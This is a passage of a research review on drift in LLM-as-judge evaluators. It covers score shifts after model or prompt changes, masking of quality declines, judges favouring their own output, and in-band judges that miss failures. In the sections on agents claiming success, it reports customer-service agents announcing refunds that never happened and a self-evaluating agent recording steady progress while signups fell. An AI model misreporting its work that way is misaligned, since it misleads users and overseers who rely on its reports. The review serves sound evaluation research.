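No published study appears to have measured how the planner, executor and evaluator of one agent change on stored inputs when a model alias switches to a new model. A team could do this with a fairly simple experiment, running each stage many times on the same labelled items with the old and new models and comparing the changes item by item. The team would also need to repeat the comparison with the evaluator pinned to the old model, to find how much of any extra shared error came from the evaluator's own change.

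## What changes when the evaluator's model or prompt changes

The market-research team treats its evaluator's pass rate as a measure of report quality, but the same drafts may get different scores after the evaluator's model or prompt changes. To study this, researchers have the old and new evaluators score the same saved work, so any difference in scores must come from the evaluators.

### Three ways a score can change

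Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score that version $v$ of an evaluator gives to an item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the evaluator's assessments of the item on each criterion, such as sourcing and clarity. The evaluator multiplies each assessment by a weight from $w_v$, sums the results, and adds a constant $b_v$ that sets how lenient the evaluator is overall. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a score. A higher total always gives a higher score, though the difference may be tiny.

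If only the constant changes, the scores shift together and the items stay in the same order. The remedy is to calibrate, which means working out how to convert old scores to new ones.

If the evaluator's weighting of its criteria changes, some items change rank. Suppose one report gets 8 for sourcing and 4 for clarity, and another gets 4 and 8. An evaluator that weights the two criteria equally gives both reports a 6. A new version that puts 70% of the weight on sourcing gives them 6.8 and 5.2. No formula can convert the same old score into two different new ones, so the team has to rescore the old reports with the new evaluator.

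If $g_v$ becomes almost flat, nearly every item gets the same score. Calibration can't help because the scores no longer reflect the differences between items. Zhang and Yang advise against using the new evaluator for that task, at least with that prompt. They estimate that about 200 calls on saved items are enough to tell which of the three changes has occurred.

### Three upgrades with frozen weights

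Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. They used downloaded weights so that no provider could change the models during the study. Each version scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already scored and checked for flaws. Zhang and Yang built a test set of 48 proposals, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, and used up to 300 others as a wider pool.

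The table gives the changes in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. The last column is the share of the top-scoring 30% that changed when the new version did the scoring.

| Upgrade | Test set | Wider pool | Change in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, but uncertain | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

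Qwen's change was mostly an overall shift in scores. Much of the turnover in its top 30% was noise, since 24% to 29% of the selection also changed when the same version scored the pool twice. Calibration worked only when the conversion was fitted to suitable proposals. A conversion fitted to 24 proposals from the test set overcorrected, leaving a gap about as large in the other direction. Conversions fitted to 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the average gap, but they did little to correct the scores of individual proposals, which had moved by different amounts.

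Gemma's small average change combines larger changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of the pool that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest. Gemma 4 also ranked the proposals differently. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.51, while each version's correlation with its own second scoring was at least 0.70. Using more of the scale could explain the shifts at both ends, but not the change in order.

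Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so it hardly distinguished good proposals from bad ones. Its average was higher than its predecessor's, but calling it "more lenient" would miss this problem. The problem didn't show in its written comments either, because it returned valid output and wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, unlike its predecessor, so the failure was in turning an assessment into a number.

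That failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the scoring prompt raised the standard deviation of Mistral Small 3.2's scores on the test set from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the older version's 0.94. On 48 code-review items, the new version's scores didn't collapse, though it was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one. A team that tested the new version only on code could miss the collapse before using it to grade reports.

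The 59% turnover is less certain than the collapse, because with so many tied scores the top 30% depends heavily on how ties are broken. Zhang and Yang's later check for noise implies a turnover of about 34%, 14 points more than the average when one version scored the pool twice. The older Mistral's scoring was also inconsistent, and 38% of its selection changed when it scored the pool again.

### Why the same facts did not close the gaps

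Zhang and Yang tested whether the gaps arise because the newer models know more about the subject. They had a separate model extract five or six neutral facts from each proposal, then added them to the prompt for both versions of Qwen and Gemma. If knowledge explained the gaps, sharing these facts should have brought the two versions' scores together. Across 128 proposals, the gap shrank by an average of only 0.06 SD, which could easily be chance.

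Uninformative facts had at least as large an effect. For one proposal about a reinforcement-learning method, they included a general definition of reinforcement learning. Any small effect the facts had therefore seems to come from having a list in the prompt, regardless of its content.

This suggests that the versions differ in how they use the same information. It doesn't prove it, because Zhang and Yang deliberately kept judgments out of the facts, which covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found. If the newer model spots a serious flaw that the older one misses, a neutral summary of the proposal won't help the older one find it. Lists of specific defects covered 29% of the flaws, but they narrowed the gap only for Qwen, barely changed it for Gemma, and had no clear effect in a planned repeat with Mistral. Nobody has yet tried the experiment with evidence written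 by experts.

The evaluators' written reasons suggest that the versions also assess the proposals differently. Among Qwen's proposals whose score moved by at least a point, 46% got essentially the same assessment from both versions but a different score. For Gemma and Mistral the figures were 19% and 16%, and in most large changes the two versions cited different defects. A single language model classified these reasons without a human check, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest a gap in the formula, which assumes that both versions make the same assessments $z(x)$ and differ only in how they use them.

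### The essay-grading audit

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether an update can make an evaluator stricter or more lenient while its agreement with people stays the same. Sunkavalli called this "silent drift" and registered the hypothesis before collecting any data. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model graded every essay three times.

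The table reports agreement as weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Update | Change in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
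| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The hypothesis failed because four of the five updates clearly changed agreement as well as the average score. The Llama update also changed the average score, but its effect on agreement was inconclusive. Sunkavalli therefore calls version updates "loud". The largest shift in average score was 13% of the scale, whereas the average scores of two trained people grading the same English essays differed by about 1% of the scale.

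The update is "loud" only to someone who has human scores, because it shows up as a change in agreement with them. Suppose a school gets new essays every month and has no human scores for them. After the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would fall by 133 points, and it might conclude that its students were writing worse. Having both versions grade the same saved essays would expose the shift without human scores, but wouldn't show which version was closer to the human standard.

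Even with human scores, a team can miss the change by choosing the wrong statistic. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the ordinary correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change correlation but has some effect on weighted kappa. That effect also helps to explain why the updates were noticeable. Eleven of the twelve models graded more strictly than people did, and both updates that made a model more lenient also brought it closer to the human scores.

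Calibration removed the average shift but not the disagreements about individual essays. Calibrating each Sonnet version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing. Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1% before calibration. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

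All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the differences could come from the serving software instead of the weights. The cause matters little to a customer who wants to know whether scores from before and after an update are comparable. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they are a less reliable standard than official exam marks.

### Editing the evaluator's prompt

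Changing only the prompt can change an evaluator just as much as changing its model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports a test in which the same model judged the same eight saved outputs under three versions of a judging prompt. The average score rose from 0 out of 10 under the first version to 8 under the second, which also stopped marking the outputs as format failures, and to 10 under the third. The test shows that a prompt change can have an effect this large, but eight outputs are too few to show how large such effects usually are.

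In a much larger test, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 evaluator models 880 items under two wordings meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated each wording to measure how often a model disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same. Rewording changed verdicts more than repetition did on all four types of task, but the effect met the paper's threshold for practical importance on only two. Ratings from 1 to 5 were the least stable, with an effect about three times that of the next least stable task. Choosing a larger model from the same family did not reliably protect against the effect.

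*JudgeSense* measures only whether verdicts change, so it doesn't show which wording produces better verdicts. In a smaller test of two judges on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a different prompt template reversed the usual winner in 5 of 20 cases. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in more than wording.

A prompt can also suit one model but not its successor. The rewording that partly repaired Mistral Small 3.2's scoring barely changed the spread of scores from version 3.1. A team that keeps its prompt fixed during an upgrade to make the comparison fair may be testing the new model with a prompt that works unusually badly for it.

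Some edits change the standard on purpose, as when Yitao Li simulated a changed judge by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt. Suppose the market-research team changes its rubric from "a source for every figure" to "a source for every important figure". More drafts will probably pass, and the dashboard will show an improvement even though the reports are no better. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* therefore recommends against pooling scores from different versions of a judging prompt.

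### When the evaluator stays the same but the cases change

An evaluator can also lose agreement with people while its model and prompt stay fixed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this "judge drift". Only the items it evaluates have changed, so this isn't drift in the sense of premise 1.

Kleinkop and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 rate 500 turns from online-shopping chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias. After item 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. Software adjusted the judging prompt at intervals to fit the human scores, but not between items 164 and 265, so the evaluator was the same just before and after the change.

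With one tuning method, GPT-5.4 nano's average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points after one change in the mix, from 0.36 to 1.10 after another, and only from 0.47 to 0.57 in a third case. In the first case, the average error of a Gemma evaluator tuned with a similar method rose from 0.34 to 1.04.

The tuning probably contributed to the problem. In the first two cases, the published figures imply that GPT-5.4 nano's untuned prompt had a much larger error than the tuned one before the change, but a smaller error after it. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the tuned prompts had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, though their experiment doesn't prove it. Later rounds of tuning generally brought the error back down, but they relied on immediate human scores for every item, which few teams have.

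Fine-tuned evaluators can also become less accurate as the models they judge change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2025) used answers from older, weaker models to train three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to choose the correct answer to a maths problem from two options. When these evaluators judged answers from newer, stronger models, their accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training method.

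In eight of the nine combinations, an evaluator trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Retraining on newer answers helped every time, by up to 7.6 points, though the gains were minimal with one method.

These results, like those of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, show a limit to what a team gains by pinning its evaluator. If the market-research team pins the evaluator and upgrades the other three stages, the same evaluator will still produce the scores, but the reports may no longer resemble the ones the team used to check the evaluator.

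### Newer evaluators are not reliably stricter

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Besides the three open-weight upgrades, they compared two pairs of models through providers' APIs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the test set and 0.73 SD on the wider pool, where a third of the proposals crossed the acceptance threshold. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash.

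Together with Sunkavalli's five pairs, this makes ten replacements. The new evaluator was more lenient in five and stricter in four, and the direction is uncertain for Gemma. The direction can reverse within one model family, as it did when Sonnet 4.5 graded more leniently than Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 graded much more strictly than either. It can also depend on the task, since Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared on code review. Ten pairs that researchers happened to choose can't show how often each direction occurs, but they do show that newer evaluators aren't always stricter or always more lenient.

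A newer evaluator isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models on three sets of human preferences. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable change in accuracy, and the largest difference was about two percentage points.

Some upgrades do help. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4's ranking of the proposals was closer to the human reviewers' than any other open-weight model's, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.35 for the next best. After allowing for noise, they found that upgrading to Gemma 4 also changed the top 30% more than any other upgrade did. A team could have good reason to switch to such an evaluator but still be unable to compare this month's scores with last month's.

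## How quality can fall while the score stays the same

The market-research team's dashboard doesn't compare old and new evaluators on the same saved drafts. Each week the drafts are new, and the evaluator may have changed too. Premise 4 is that masking can occur, meaning that the two changes offset each other and the reports get worse while the pass rate barely moves.

### Two changes in one number

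Let $Q_t$ be the share of drafts that are good at date $t$, and $S_t$ the share that the evaluator passes. The evaluator's error is $E_t = S_t - Q_t$. Between two dates,

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

If the score is flat, quality may be flat too, or it may have fallen by ten points while the evaluator's error rose by ten. You can't tell which from the score alone. This is true of any evaluator, because the error is defined as the score minus the actual quality. Yitao Li makes the same point about alarms, since a falling score can mean a worse system or a changed judge.

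It helps to split the error into its two kinds. If the evaluator passes a share $a$ of the good drafts and a share $b$ of the bad ones, the pass rate is

$$S = Qa + (1-Q)b$$

Fiedler (2026) applies this formula to language-model judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Epidemiologists use the same formula to relate the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction based on it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

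Suppose the market-research agent's alias switches to a new model, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are good | 80% | 70% |
| Good drafts that pass | 95% | 97% |
| Bad drafts that pass | 20% | 40% |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Bad drafts among those that pass | 5% | 15% |

The pass rate before the switch is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.799. The pass rate on the dashboard has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points, but bad reports are now three times as common among the first drafts that go straight to clients.

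The change in the pass rate has three parts. With $a$ and $b$ at their old values and $Q'$ for the new quality,

$$\Delta S = (a-b)\,\Delta Q + Q'\,\Delta a + (1-Q')\,\Delta b$$

In the example, worse drafts lower the score by 7.5 points, passing more of the good drafts raises it by 1.4, and passing more of the bad ones raises it by 6.0.

If the evaluator had stayed the same, the pass rate would have fallen to 72.5%. The dashboard would still have shown only three-quarters of the loss, because $a-b$ is 0.75. Fiedler uses this difference, known as Youden's J, to measure how well an evaluator separates good work from bad. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, while one with a J of 0 passes good and bad work equally often, so its score doesn't respond to quality. When J is near zero, quality can therefore fall with little change in the score, even if the evaluator hasn't changed.

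If the team knows $a$ and $b$ from human labels, it can work back from the pass rate to the quality, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$Q = \frac{S-b}{a-b}$$

But the two rates have to be current. The formula gives the correct 70% with the new rates but 79.9% with the old ones, so a team using the old rates would miss the decline even after correcting its score.

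The evaluator's error rates can also change when the evaluator doesn't, because they depend on which model's work it judges. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, a ten-point fall in quality would lower the pass rate by about one point. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

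### When the evaluator becomes more lenient

Most of the masking in the example comes from the evaluator passing more bad drafts. Model updates and prompt edits can both make an evaluator more lenient, though they can also make it stricter.

Switching to a more accurate evaluator can also hide a decline in quality. Suppose the old evaluator wrongly rejects 15% of good drafts, the new one wrongly rejects only 5%, and both pass 20% of bad drafts. If the share of good drafts falls from 80% to 70% when the team switches, the pass rate rises slightly, from 72% to 72.5%, while the share of bad drafts among those that pass rises from 5.6% to 8.3%. A team that chooses the new evaluator because it agrees better with people can therefore still be misled by the trend in the pass rate.

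### When the evaluator favours its own work

An evaluator can also pass bad work because it makes the same mistakes as the executor, and correlated errors between models are common. A more specific possibility is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output higher than equally good output from another model.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested this on 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Eight models answered every question, then each model scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank and score each model gave its own answer with the average rank and score the other seven gave that answer.

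| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answer | Extra points it gave its own answer (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 1.26 places without the scoring rubric, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09, so hiding who wrote a draft is unlikely to reduce this bias.

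The scores are more relevant to a dashboard that grades one draft at a time, and they are much less uniform. They also reflect how strict each judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges gave them but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, which suggests that it grades all answers strictly. Neither column shows how much a model would inflate its own pass rate. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so it isn't known which judges were closer to expert opinion.

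Pass/fail criteria provide a closer comparison. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as passed. On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own output than with the output of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make it with its own output, but it judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so a large ratio need not mean many errors. On the text criteria, the bias was statistically significant for only two judges. A majority vote of five models reduced the bias there but didn't remove it.

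The main objection to such findings is that models tend to fail on questions they find hard, where they would judge anyone's answer poorly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies with an extra control. In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured again. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some real bias remained, particularly in Gemma 2 9B, which favoured its own inferior answers 23 points more than other models' inferior answers.

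Those were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and report that self-preference persists in newer models. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found none when two current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded against a rubric. Both rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and Luna did so by a larger margin. Luna gave Sonnet's answers an average of 0.886 and its own 0.874, while Sonnet gave its own answers 0.864 and Luna's 0.861.

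Bad work passes and affects clients in the same way whatever the cause, but the fix depends on the cause. Using a second company's model should help against favouritism, but it will help much less with questions that most models find hard.

A decline can also still show if the evaluator has always overrated its own drafts by the same amount, because the scores are too high at both dates. If this self-preference grows, however, the scores may rise or hold steady even though the reports are worse. This could happen when the team moves its synthesiser from another company's model to the evaluator's own model. An alias switch replaces the synthesiser and the evaluator together, so it has this effect only if the new model favours its own drafts more than the old one did. The wide range in Ansari and colleagues' table makes that plausible, but they compared different models at one date, not successive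 versions behind one alias.

### When the evaluator cannot see the failure

An evaluator is in-band if it judges only from what the agent produced, and out-of-band if it also checks the outside world, for example by querying a database. The market-research evaluator is in-band, so it can't detect when a draft has lost the caveat about plant-based milks. For that fault, $a$ equals $b$, so the pass rate stays the same however often the fault occurs.

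Agents make this worse when they report success after failing. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer it has refunded $686, but the database shows no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from simulated customer service. The agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures.

Advani then asked five language models whether agents had completed their tasks, using five prompts. None of the combinations scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges tended to rate a task as completed when the agent's closing message was confident, whether or not the action had succeeded. They also had the tool results, so missing evidence was only part of the problem. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges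 included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, the agent falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. Outside checks may have discouraged false claims, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani warns that one such domain can't establish the cause.

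An evaluator can also detect a fault without lowering the score. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 generated test conversations, the quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate still failed none of them.

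The judge's rubric had only three categories, which covered whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Of the 114 notes about the cart or the order confirmation, the judge filed 113 under brand voice. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through an order and then asked to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed that under brand voice too. The choice of category didn't affect the gate's result, because the gate's code never read the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate would have reported the same perfect result with 230 defects as with 23, and the correction formula can't correct that result because it would divide by zero.

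### An agent that always reported progress

A small experiment from July 2026, reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), compared in-band and out-of-band evaluators directly. An agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more signups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many users would sign up, based on four features: a clear button, the size of the page, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. Each group of simulated users stayed the same throughout a run, so luck couldn't turn a gain into a loss. The agent had no network access to the simulator, which the researchers confirmed at the start of every run.

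The agent, task and tools stayed the same, and only the evaluator varied. The harness kept the edits that the evaluator accepted and reverted those it rejected.

- The self-evaluator accepted whatever the agent claimed was an improvement.
- The in-band judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative edits could reduce signups.
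- The out-of-band evaluator accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

Each of the three evaluators ran three times for six cycles, making 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56% of the cycles brought none. The table gives averages over each evaluator's three runs, which started from about 33 signups.

| | Self | In-band judge | Out-of-band |
|---|---|---|---|
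| Edits accepted, out of 6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Accepted edits that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Signups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The out-of-band evaluator's zero was guaranteed, because it used the same measure that defined a gain. The more informative result is that the strongest in-band judge still accepted so many harmful edits. Every accepted edit that brought no gain had reduced signups. In one case, the judge approved a redesigned banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23.

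In one run with the self-evaluator, the first three edits raised signups from 33 to 47, 95 and 104. The next three edits added customer quotes and similar material, and signups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The evaluator accepted all six edits, so its record showed steady progress even after signups began to fall.

The judge was poor at assessing effects it couldn't see, but the same model was reliable in a second task, where the evidence was in front of it. The site had to meet five stated requirements, such as exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted every useful edit and no useless ones. The self-evaluator still accepted every edit, and half of them achieved nothing.

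Park and Choi also tested whether the out-of-band evaluator helped because it gave the agent the number of signups each edit had produced. When it returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the average was 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when it also gave the number. With three runs each, that difference means little, but the small gap suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad edits.

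This is a pilot, and its percentages are very uncertain. The figures in the table imply that the judge's 44% is four edits out of nine. Park and Choi also wrote the rules that decided which edits attracted users, and different rules would give different percentages. They registered their hypotheses in advance but later changed the definition of a false acceptance. The original counted only edits with exactly no effect, and under it all three evaluators would have scored zero. The revised one also counts edits that do harm, which is sensible, but changing the definition makes the registration less valuable.

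The motivating case was a real web service whose agent had run for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop evaluated 57 of its own cycles and accepted them all, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed flat or at zero. This is a single anonymous case with no comparison group.

### Feedback that makes the work worse

The in-band judge in the website experiment did not know how users would react. Evaluators of written reports often lack the source documents. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak measured the effect of this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) by giving the same judges the same work with and without its source.

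In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

Three judges checked 1,100 factual claims with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims they flagged and the share of good claims they accepted, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the best result without the document was far below the worst with it.

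These figures convert to Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Without the document, J is between 0.13 and 0.17, so a ten-point fall in quality would lower the pass rate by less than two points. With the document, the pass rate would fall by five to six points.

A judge without the source can also be too strict. On news summaries, one such judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. Its pass rate would be low, but would still change only slightly with quality.

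A judge like this can itself lower quality when it is part of a loop. Kumar and colleagues gave judges' complaints to the models that had written the answers, asked them to revise, and scored the revisions automatically. One comparison group received only an instruction to revise, and another received a correct report from the checking program.

| | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved |
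|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction-following task, the uninformed judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. With no complaints, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. On a smaller set of answers, the share of requirements met kept falling over several rounds, from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

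The effect in the first column is larger than most teams would see, because that judge saw neither the user's request nor the requirements. When the judge saw the request but not the formatting and length requirements, revision still lowered the share of those requirements met by 8 points. Uninformed complaints from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also made the answers worse on all three tasks. The revising models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, and stronger models might ignore more of the bad advice.

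The other columns are less clear. On the question-answering task, uninformed complaints did about as much damage as no complaints. On arithmetic, an empty instruction to revise was by far the worst option, probably because it prompted the models to change answers that were already right. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before most of the runs. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the preset thresholds, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

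The market-research team could miss this kind of damage entirely, because its dashboard scores first drafts and the damage happens during revision. If the evaluator flags a correct caveat because it can't trace the caveat's source, the synthesiser may remove it. The dashboard then records a good draft as a failure, and the client receives a worse report that no one has sampled.

### When masking does not happen

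Masking requires the evaluator's error to rise as quality falls. If the evaluator becomes stricter instead, it causes a false alarm. Suppose the quality of the drafts stays at 80%, but a new evaluator passes only 85% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The pass rate drops from 80% to 70%, and the team spends time looking for a fault in a pipeline that hasn't changed. A new evaluator can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Researchers have compared too few replacements to show which is more common, so it is unknown whether teams should expect more false alarms or more masking. A shared blind spot would make masking more likely, but it is also unknown how often an alias switch creates one.

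A loss of quality can go unnoticed even if the two changes don't cancel exactly. If the evaluator in the first example had gone from passing 20% of bad drafts to passing 30%, rather than 40%, the pass rate would have fallen by about three points. With 100 sampled drafts at each date, chance typically moves the difference between the two pass rates by about six points, so the three-point fall would be too small to distinguish from chance, even though quality had fallen by ten points.

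Using tests and real outcomes can keep the agent's account from influencing its score, but only for what they measure. When the website agent removed the step that verified users' email addresses, simulated signups rose by seven, and the out-of-band evaluator would have counted that as a gain. The in-band judge had rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users, and a real business might well have preferred that decision. For the oat milk report, a program could open the trade association's page and check which products the growth figure covers. But only later sales figures will show whether demand in Portugal is growing, long after the client has read the report.

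## Recorded incidents in which checks looked good while quality fell

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of incidents in which their products got worse and their own checks initially missed it. These incidents are hard to use as evidence of evaluator drift, because a good score on worse work can have a simpler explanation. The tests may never have covered the behaviour that changed, or they may have been too noisy to detect the change.

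### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces weeks of complaints about the coding agent to three changes in its harness. The API that developers call directly was unaffected.

| Change | Dates active | Who could notice | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
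| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | No fault |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No decline |

Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss in quality from lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. The company accepted the loss because high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal evaluations caught none of the three issues, which is too strong a claim for this one.

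The caching bug was harder to see. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for an edit remain available on later turns. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic wrote code to delete the old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Instead, the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. The model continued with less and less record of its decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

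This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that ran a fresh session without a pause could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

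The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Even NinjaHawk's daily test of Opus 5.5 could not have reliably detected a drop that small.

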